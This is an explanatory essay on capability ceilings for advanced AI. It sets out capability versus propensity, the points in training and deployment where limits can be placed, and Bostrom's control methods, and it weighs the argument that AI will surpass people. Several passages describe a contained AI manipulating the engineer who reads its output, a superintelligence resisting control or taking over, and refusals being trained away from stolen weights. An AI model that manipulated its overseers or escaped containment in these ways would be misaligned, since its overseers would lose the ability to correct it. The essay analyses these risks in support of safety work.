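# Capability ceilings and deliberate limits on advanced AI systems

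## What a capability is, and where a limit can be placed

Digital computers have beaten people at arithmetic and at recalling stored facts for decades. More recently, software that learns from examples has spread into work that once seemed to require people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, lists licensing exams in law and medicine among the tests that leading systems now pass. One question is whether such systems will outperform people across tasks in general, or whether their performance will level off. The other is whether people could deliberately keep them below some level, for instance by leaving subjects out of the training material, running them on less hardware, or passing laws on who may build what. Both questions depend on the meanings of "can" and "human level", which different people use in different ways.

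### Capability, propensity and permission

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue and answer text. Suppose one is good at finding software flaws that let intruders in. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.) The model's developer has trained it to refuse most requests for such flaws, and the company's servers reject those requests from everyone except a few approved security firms. An ordinary customer asks the model to search a bank's code and gets nothing. Can the model find the flaws?

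A capability is what a system can do when someone competent tries to get its best performance, whether or not it normally does so or is allowed to. Getting that performance through better prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical version of the definition, in which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes, and the quotation marks around "tried" leave open whether a program tries to do anything.

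Under this definition, success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that repeatedly finds real flaws has the capability, but one that fails may have been prompted badly. A second tester who lets the model run the suspect program and gives it an hour to think may get a different result. A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore always depends on how thoroughly someone has tested it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a system is below a capability limit.

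The refusals are a matter of propensity, what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show why this calls for different mathematics. Test designers often model the chance of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. More of a propensity may not. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average those are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a timid system goes wrong in one direction and a reckless one in the other. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band of propensity within which success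 is likely.

They tested this on six families of language models, raising or lowering four traits in each model, including risk aversion. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The study covered only four traits, and its questions were deliberately easy so that skill would not affect the results. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method to more traits. The flaw-finding model fits this account reasonably well, because it helps burglars if it has too little reluctance and refuses the bank's own engineers if it has too much.

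Permission, meaning what a system is allowed to do, is set outside the model, in the server software and customer contracts, and the company can change it in an afternoon. A thief who copied the model would immediately escape these restrictions and have the model's full capability. The model's refusals would remain until the thief trained them away.

### Human level: which humans, at what, with which tools

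Human performance is a poor unit of measurement because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase "human-level" has no fixed reference point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that this vagueness lets whoever makes the claim pick a favorable comparison group without saying so, and widen or narrow the set of tasks afterwards. Both papers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that matches people across all kinds of tasks. Stating the reference group, the task and the tools fixes the problem for a single comparison.

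Published definitions compare AI systems with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that compares a system with skilled adults and sets its steps at their 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, calls for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The choice of group matters a lot because a system can beat the median of a representative sample and still be useless next to any professional. For example, most adults would find no flaws in a bank's software, so a model that finds one easy flaw would do both.

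Then there is generality, the breadth of tasks on which one system does well. Burnell and colleagues split cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would place a system at a percentile in each one instead of giving a single grade. Three familiar machines come out very differently depending on the test:

| Test | Pocket calculator | Chess program | Language model |
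|---|---|---|---|
| One task, against a skilled adult without tools | Far ahead at long multiplication | Far ahead at chess | Ahead on many exam questions, behind on other tasks |
| The same task, when the adult may use the machine too | Level | No lead: the adult can copy its moves | Depends on what the adult can add |
| At least the median adult in all ten faculties | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

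The last cell is undecided partly because tests are lacking. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* scored models up to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest, and concluded that AI still lacked many core human abilities. That conclusion is now a year old, and later models need new scores.

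Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, which is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This dependence is useful for setting limits, because removing a tool reduces what the system can do without changing the model.

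### Natural and imposed ceilings

A natural ceiling is a level that performance would not pass even if nobody tried to limit it. Noughts and crosses has a natural ceiling because perfect play, which a bright child can learn, guarantees at least a draw, and no amount of further intelligence improves on it. An imposed ceiling is a level that developers or governments decide a system must not pass. A truck that tops out at 90 km/h because its engine is weak has a natural ceiling, while a truck with a speed limiter set to 90 has an imposed one.

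A plateau in published AI scores can have several causes. The methods may have reached their limit, the test may have no harder questions left, the testers may have failed to draw out everything the system can do, or the developers may be keeping their best system to themselves. The cause matters because a natural ceiling needs no enforcement, whereas an imposed one lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. A natural ceiling could also lie far above human level, in which case it would be no substitute for a deliberate limit.

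### How developers make and run a model

Limits can be placed at several points between the raw data and the customer. The stages below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers begin by collecting text, code, pictures and sound, mostly from the internet. They remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful material, which may include documents containing dangerous knowledge. This filtering is the first point at which they can limit a capability. A model that finds software flaws would learn less about computer break-ins if its training data left out accounts of them, although it would still learn a good deal from ordinary programming manuals.

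The next stage is pretraining. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. The network predicts how a stretch of text continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the training compute. Building a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so training scale is a second place where a company or government can set a limit, by capping compute. Such a cap is blunt because it holds back the flaw-finding model's harmless skills, such as French, along with its ability to break into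 systems.

Pretraining produces a base model that has a lot of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Rewards that reflect human preferences mostly shape the model's propensities, including its refusals, while rewards from automatic checks, as in mathematics or programming, build skill. For example, a developer could reward the model each time it crashes a test program through a real flaw, and the model would get better at crashing programs this way. The choice of training tasks is therefore another place to set a limit, since the developer can leave that task out.

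After training, everything the model has learned is in its weights, a very large file of numbers. A developer can alter the weights to try to remove some knowledge or skill, which is called unlearning. Anyone else who has the file can also train the model further, perhaps to put the skill back. Some companies publish their weights for download and cannot recall them afterwards.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it also uses compute. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can reason at greater length. An operator can restrict these resources by shortening the reasoning or by using slower chips or less memory. The operator also decides which tools the model gets. Software that lets a model browse the web, execute code and keep notes turns it into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps.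 If the flaw-finder cannot execute code, it has to work from reading alone.

The last place to set a limit is where users access the model. Most people use a web page or programming interface that the company controls, so the company can filter inputs and outputs and ask customers to identify themselves. A limit here changes only what users are permitted to do, because the capability is still in the model's weights.

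Two developments make these limits harder to place well. First, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and inference compute. A cap on pretraining alone therefore limits capabilities less than it used to. Second, distillation lets a weaker "student" model learn from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A developer who filters the original training data but then trains on outputs from an unfiltered teacher may reintroduce what the filter removed.

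### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

The usual vocabulary for this subject predates today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about machines that far exceed people in nearly every field. John Danaher, summarizing the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), starts with the example of hiring an agent to view houses for you. The agent knows more than you do about how hard he looked, and he cares more about his fee than about finding you a good house. Developers of a very capable AI system are in the same position, and their agent may be cleverer than they are.

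Bostrom saw two broad remedies. Capability control restricts what the system can do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* describes motivation selection as influencing what the system wants to do. This second remedy has four forms. Direct specification writes out the goals or rules, domesticity gives the system only modest aims, indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out the right aims, and augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. In Bostrom's view, developers have to apply either remedy before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to resist.

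Capability control also comes in four kinds. One is boxing, which narrows the channels between the system and the world. The flaw-finder might run on a computer with no network connection, inspect a copy of the bank's program, and report its findings to an engineer in writing. Boxing makes the system less useful, and the protection is imperfect because the engineer who reads the findings is also a channel and could be manipulated.

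Incentive methods arrange a system's environment so that it benefits from cooperating. Bostrom's most detailed example is a system that values only secret reward tokens, which its operators hand over one at a time. The first token is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the system could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, that behaving carries less than a 1% risk, and that the system gets no more tokens after losing one. A misbehaving system can then expect at most 98% of the remaining value, even if it would collect every later token whenever it got away with it. A well-behaved one can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Behaving is therefore slightly better, but only if the system believes those risks. Bostrom doubted that it would keep trusting the people who hold the tokens. Danaher fairly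 remarks that the method seems to overlap with motivation selection, since the tokens give the system a reason not to act without reducing its ability to do so.

Stunting limits a system's intelligence, knowledge or resources, for example by giving it slow hardware, a small memory or a narrow range of data. Data filtering and cuts in running resources are therefore both forms of stunting. The right degree of stunting is hard to achieve. Narrowing the data may also restrict the system's knowledge less than expected, since a sufficiently intelligent system could infer a lot about the world from a collection of facts about peptide chemistry.

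Tripwires are automatic checks that shut a project down if they detect, for example, an attempt to escape containment, a sudden jump in ability, or suspicious changes inside the system. A developer might test the flaw-finder every week and halt training once it could break into a well-defended network. Companies have since adopted thresholds of roughly this sort. Part of Bostrom's worry was that developers may grow impatient with tripwires that keep stopping their work.

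Bostrom's four kinds of capability control don't fully fit present practice. He had in mind a system with aims of its own, but a rule that only approved security firms may use a system that finds security flaws is meant to guard against customers with bad aims, and it doesn't clearly belong to any of the four.

Bostrom also expected little of capability control in the long run and treated it as a temporary supplement to motivation selection. A reader's notes on a later chapter, posted as *Superintelligence* (2020), give the reason: people cannot restrain a superintelligence forever, so they had better get its values right. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of the book, attributes to him the stronger claim that only motivation selection has a chance of averting a machine takeover. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book mostly favorably, was less convinced that the problem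 was so hard, and wondered whether Bostrom had given enough thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the same chapter, explains what "temporary" involves. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a powerful system, because while one developer carefully limits its system, a careless one elsewhere can build a system without limits and overtake it. Capability control therefore works much like slowing down research, by giving people time to find something better. The notes then suggest that this may be too gloomy, because a limited system might still be useful enough to help its makers reach a more stable position. The flaw-finder, for example, could stay in its box and help engineers repair holes in the software that banks and hospitals run on before a stronger, less restricted system exploits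 them. Whether this would work in general depends on how much of that protective work a system can do while it is still weak enough to contain, and on how long the careless developer takes.

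## The argument that digital systems will outperform people in general

Whether anyone needs to impose a ceiling depends partly on whether AI systems would pass human level without one. The case that they would draws on several writers and has four premises:

1. A digital computer can have general ability like a person's.
2. A digital version of that ability can have more speed, memory, exactness and communication than a brain, and developers can copy it.
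3. These advantages raise performance on most tasks, and not only on recall and arithmetic.
4. Nothing makes development stop once a system equals people.

If all four hold, digital systems will outperform people across most tasks unless something interrupts the work. The argument sets no date.

The philosopher David Chalmers did the most careful work on the first and last premises. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries, that AI more intelligent than anyone will follow within decades, and that AI far beyond that will come soon after. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 commentaries and kept to the thesis. The claims about digital advantages come mainly from Bostrom and the researcher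 Kaj Sotala. The third premise is the most likely to fail.

### Whether a computer can have general ability

Chalmers gives two reasons to think that digital systems will outperform people in general. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, with parts that obey physical laws as those of any other organ do. A close enough simulation of those parts will behave roughly as a person does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex to repeat, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case here.

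Several philosophers have argued that computers cannot do what human brains do. John Searle and Ned Block held that a program could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. They may be right, but the argument that digital systems will outperform people concerns only what those systems can do. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Neural networks don't work that way either, and they run on ordinary digital chips.

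Roger Penrose's objection, that the brain exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, is harder to dismiss. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. This reply defends his own thesis, which covers artificial systems of any kind, but not an argument about digital ones, because it might be impossible to copy such a machine's memory like a file. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes the same drawback in a less exotic machine, a low-power analog computer that could learn by using the quirks of its own hardware. What it learned would be lost when that hardware failed, and a newer machine would have to learn slowly by mimicking the older one. If general ability needed hardware like this, machines might equal people and still lack most of the advantages below. There is little evidence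 that it does, though Chalmers doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

Computing power no longer looks like the obstacle to matching human performance. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) instead counted the brain's 100 trillion synapses, each firing 1 to 100 times a second, and got between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. A single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, has similar computing power.

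Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites estimates that simulating a brain in biological detail would take 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, but adds that AI designers may use any algorithm that works and needn't copy the biology. In 2010, Chalmers thought the missing piece was software.

### What digital hardware and software add

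AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten advantages from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, half in hardware and half in software. The table sets out the main physical comparisons. The figures come from Bostrom's list except for the reading speed, which is Erdil's, and the brain's power use, which is from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

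| | Brain | Digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 m/s along a nerve fiber | 300,000,000 m/s along an optical link |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons in a skull | A warehouse or larger |
| Material in use at once | Four or five chunks | 50,000 words, read in ten seconds (2024) |
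| Power | About 20 watts | Much more |

A processor's components switch ten million times faster than a brain's, but the full advantage applies only to work that has to happen in sequence. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once, which is why Erdil's total for the brain is close to that of one chip. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, so it would run algorithms that need millions of consecutive steps too slowly to be useful.

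Signal speed mainly limits how large a brain could grow. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain must be smaller than about 110 liters, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. The human brain is about 1.5 liters, so by this standard its nerves are fast enough for its present size.

Memory is the hardest of these to compare. Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM. Working memory holds chunks, which are units of meaning such as a familiar phrase, and a person who holds five of them can relate each to the others. A language model's closest equivalent is its context window, the text it can consult while it answers. Erdil reported in December 2024 that many models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about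 them with reasonable accuracy. A person would need over three hours to read that much. Still, this is closer to taking an open-book exam than to holding 50,000 words in mind at once. Estimates of the brain's long-term storage are also uncertain. Bostrom cites one of about a billion bits, and Moravec's is nearly a million times as large.

Carlsmith draws a more modest conclusion from numbers like these, and I think it is the right one. He concludes that the brain is a "specific and limited organ" and that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. Sotala cites a physical bound of about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second for a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter. That bound leaves a lot of room above the brain, but it doesn't show how to build anything that uses it.

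The software advantages matter more for general ability. Developers can edit a program, test thousands of variants and copy the best. They can also combine what the copies learn. For example, a thousand copies of a neural network can start with identical weights and each process different text. Computers calculate how to change each copy's weights to reduce its errors, then average these changes and apply the result to every copy. The copies remain identical, and each has learned from all the text. People have to share knowledge through speech and writing, which is much slower. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton describes the digital method as millions of times more efficient.

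This kind of sharing works only between copies of the same network. Some of it also compensates for a weakness in how these networks learn. Erdil points out that leading models already used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, yet were not superhuman at everything. He infers that the brain must have better learning algorithms for some things.

Sotala adds that people get bored and tired. They also answer an easier question than the one asked, for instance by guessing a company's future growth from its past growth, and may hold beliefs because it makes them popular. Sotala suggests that an artificial mind might never have such biases, but this is less convincing for models trained on human writing, which contains the same mistakes. Improved algorithms are a better-supported advantage. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one production-planning problem improved by a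 factor of 43 million, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Sotala concedes that most of the software advantages depend on how easily someone can understand and modify a mind. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improvement could be slow.

### Whether the advantages carry over to most tasks

The history of computing gives reason to doubt the third premise. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) recounts that electronic computers of the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks, but when programmed to reason, they only matched beginners at very narrow tasks. Computers that controlled robot arms took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and often failed. These machines had no general ability, despite far outperforming people at calculation and exact recall (but not in memory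 capacity, since the earliest had only a few thousand bytes).

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as logic and checkers, are easy for computers, while tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing and walking, are hard for computers. Moravec's explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, while abstract thought is recent and people are not very good at it. The brain is so badly suited to long division that billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. Moravec imagines a surgeon rewiring the brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, which would make it a million times faster than the early computers. Those computers' lead in arithmetic therefore did not show that they were close to people in anything else.

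The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He writes that nobody has tested it and that it may come from which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are either easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss these tasks, so the ones they do discuss seem to fit the paradox. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until a breakthrough around 2012.

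Narayanan is probably right that the paradox is a poor guide to what AI will do next. But whether or not tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, early computers were fast and exact without being generally able. Speed, memory and copying seem to multiply abilities a system already has, so a program with no way of recognizing a cat would not gain one by running a million times faster.

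This has two exceptions, and both support the argument. First, where a program can list the possible moves and check which ones succeed, speed can substitute for insight. Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, another piece by Moravec, gives several cases, including the Logic Theorist of 1956, which found proofs about as well as a novice by searching through huge numbers of possibilities, and Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Second, fast hardware makes learning practical. Narayanan says that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind modern neural networks by the 1980s, but that the breakthrough in vision needed graphics chips. Their speed made it possible to train networks to recognize things like cats.

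A system that already had general ability could outperform people through speed alone. Suppose that someone could run the mind of an ordinary adult 10,000 times faster. It would get about 27 years of thought in one day, and could study law for eleven years overnight if it had the books. Chalmers wouldn't call it more intelligent, because he distinguishes speed from intelligence, but it would beat the original at nearly any desk job with a deadline. Sotala notes that even a small lead adds up, since a mind that is 10% faster gains more than an extra month each year.

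The fast mind would still have to wait for everything outside it. A colleague who takes ten seconds to reply would keep it waiting for 28 of its own hours. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program gains from running on many processors, and the same formula works here:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the job that speeds up and $n$ is how many times faster that share becomes. If thinking takes up 90% of a research project, laboratory work takes up the rest, and thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, then $f = 0.9$, $n = 10{,}000$, and the project finishes about ten times sooner. An ordinary adult also might not discover general relativity in 27 years, or even in 27,000. A faster mind still holds only four or five chunks at a time, and some problems may need a better idea than it could ever have. Running thousands of copies of a gifted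 mind would help more, if there were one to copy.

So the third premise looks plausible for tasks where more thought or more varied attempts would improve the result. That covers a lot of office work, programming and mathematics, but much less of nursing or plumbing, where a system also needs a good body.

Even among mental tasks, progress on one does not guarantee progress on others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but Chalmers warns that this may not hold for artificial systems. Programming ability could grow enormously without much gain in, say, the ability to make peace. He replies that a system with great design skill might be able to build another system that has the missing ability. This reply requires a weaker link between skills, but someone still has to show that the link exists.

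Narayanan's main objection is that reasoning in open-ended fields is different from reasoning in chess. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate verdicts on which were good. In medicine, a system's reasoning is limited by what people know about the body. He suggests that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth" because the same things limit human and AI reasoning. He acknowledges that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

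The best reply is that these limits exist but people are nowhere near them. No doctor has read all the medical literature or met more than a small fraction of the world's patients. A system whose copies worked in thousands of hospitals and pooled their experience, as Hinton describes, would get feedback as slowly as doctors do but would get vastly more of it. I suspect this reply works better for medicine than for law, because a patient's recovery is some evidence about the treatment, whereas winning a case may be little evidence that the argument was good. We would need evidence from actual training to know how far such data can take a system.

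### People with tools

The advantages of digital systems look less impressive when people can use calculators and databases. An accountant with a spreadsheet adds as accurately as any AI system, and a lawyer with a searchable archive does not need to memorize it. If both sides can use the same tools, exact calculation and storage mostly stop being advantages for digital systems.

Giving people tools does not cancel out digital systems' advantages in speed of thought, copying and shared learning, because the person using the tools still thinks with a biological brain. That person has to notice that a problem calls for a database search, phrase the query and read the results at human reading speed. Amdahl's formula applies again here. A tool that instantly does 90% of a job makes the person at most ten times faster, since the other 10% takes as long as before. Chalmers makes a similar point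 about brain implants and other enhancements, arguing that as long as a system keeps a biological core, the core's speed and structure will probably limit the whole system.

A person who uses an AI system as a tool should do at least as well as the system alone, provided the person knows when to leave its answers unchanged. But if the best policy is always to accept the system's answer, the person adds nothing to the performance. A test of the argument should therefore compare a general AI system with a person who has every tool except that system.

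A stronger version of the objection compares AI with organizations rather than individuals. Sotala reports James Bach's view that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so general AI would make them stronger without changing anything fundamental. Carlsmith agrees that the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, but answers that AI systems can form groups and use technology too. Sotala replies that an organization can do more things at once by hiring more people, but it can't make any of them think faster, and it loses efficiency as it grows, sometimes because a faction inside it takes over its goals. A group of identical AI copies might avoid some of these problems. Still, outperforming a pharmaceutical company is much harder than outperforming one professional with a laptop, and evidence that AI can outperform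 the professional is not evidence that it can outperform the company.

### Whether development would stop at parity

Physics gives no reason for progress to stop at the level of an adult human. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring people close to the upper limit of intelligence. He supports the fourth premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation on its own, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

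Learning from people could be a partial exception. A model that perfectly imitated human writers would only match them, so progress could pause near human level if the available data and methods limit training to imitation.

AI systems may never be exactly equal to people, because their abilities improve at different rates. By the time a system's weakest ability reached human level, the system would already read thousands of words a second and share what it learned with its copies, so the first system to match people at everything would be well ahead of them at many things.

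The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one. Chalmers's case for an explosion depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence keep producing equally large gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, they never compound to more than about 21%, so AI would still exceed human level but fall far short of superintelligence.

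The remaining possibility is that people decide to stop. Chalmers thought that if superintelligence doesn't arrive, the most likely reason is that people lack the motivation to build it or are motivated to prevent it, though he doubted that they could prevent it indefinitely. When the question came up with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't try to prevent it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

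## Where performance might stop, and where it stands now

Progress could also level off without anybody deciding that it should. Researchers have proposed several natural ceilings, which would lie at very different heights.

### Learning from human text

A language model first learns to imitate human writing, so its skill might not exceed that of the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, removed those of players above a chosen rating, and trained small language models to continue a game's written record one character at a time. The models were given no board or rules, and no reward for winning. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three difficulty settings.

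The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely choice. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a 40% chance plays it 40% of the time, while near temperature 0 it almost always plays the move with the highest chance.

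At temperature 1, the idea of a ceiling holds up. If a model perfectly imitates a mixture of $k$ players, and $R(f_i)$ is the average result of player $i$, then the model's own average result is

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a faithful imitator cannot beat the best player it learned from. (The proof assumes that every player contributes equally in every position.)

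Lowering the temperature replaces the average with something like a majority vote. Suppose ten players each find the best move in four positions out of ten and make different mistakes in the rest. In a typical position, about four pick the best move and the other six each pick a different bad one. A model that imitates them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, the same model plays the most popular move every time, which here is the best one.

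A vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If six of the ten players made the same mistake, the low-temperature model would make it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its data. A rating of 1500 is also modest, since they rated Stockfish's easiest setting in the tests at 1552.

They also proved a result that probably matters more for models trained on the whole internet. If each expert is good in one area and guesses elsewhere, a model that imitates them at low temperature can beat each of them on a test that covers several areas. A model that learned from cardiologists and tax lawyers could outscore both groups on a combined exam, even if everything it knew was already known to one group or the other.

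A system needs more than imitation to surpass the best people in a field. One option is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers, including answers no person has found. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks that no mathematician had proved.

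### Tasks without quick, reliable feedback

Learning from outcomes works only where outcomes are available, which was the main point of Narayanan's objection about open-ended reasoning. A research group, for example, may need a year to find out whether it picked a good question, and even then it won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Some direct evidence now supports the objection.

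METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published new tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at abilities relevant to AI research, including some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

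Researchers at OpenAI see a similar gap. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays a company report in which they rate themselves above the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and writing. Post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas behind the newest models. Pretraining staff had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another still trusted his own judgment about ideas more, but was not at all sure that this would last.

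Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Software is easier to check than a memo, so if feedback alone determined success, the order should be reversed. Perhaps the communication tasks staff give agents are easier, or perhaps a mediocre memo is more likely to count as a success than a mediocre program.

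Slow feedback clearly handicaps present training methods. Before calling it a ceiling, one would want to see several generations of models fail to improve on tasks with slow feedback, and METR has only just added such tasks to its tests.

### Systems that nobody can predict

Some tasks defeat any intelligence because they require a forecast that nobody can make. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives a clean example. When a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, a small difference in where it strikes becomes a larger difference in where it goes next, and the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If the uncertainty starts at $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ bounces it is

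$$\varepsilon_n = \varepsilon \times 5^n$$

Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter. After three bounces the uncertainty is 12.5 mm, and after four it is 62.5 mm, which is more than the width of a disk, so the forecast is useless. With an instrument a million times finer, accurate to about the width of an atom (10<sup>-10</sup> m), the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 10<sup>-10</sup> × 5<sup>12</sup> m, or about 2.4 cm, roughly the size of a disk. The millionfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by eight or nine bounces. AI Impacts concludes that prediction beyond 12 bounces is impossible in principle, because nothing can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom.

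In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this argument against the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in virtually every domain. They are right that chaos limits some predictions. Weather forecasting is another example, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts its limit at about two weeks ahead.

A ceiling on prediction is not the same as a ceiling on skill, however. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation leaves out the player, who has flippers and gets a fresh look at the ball each time it comes down, so the errors never build up over a whole game. Heninger himself notes that players improve by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. Another commenter, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, makes the same point about planning, arguing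 that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

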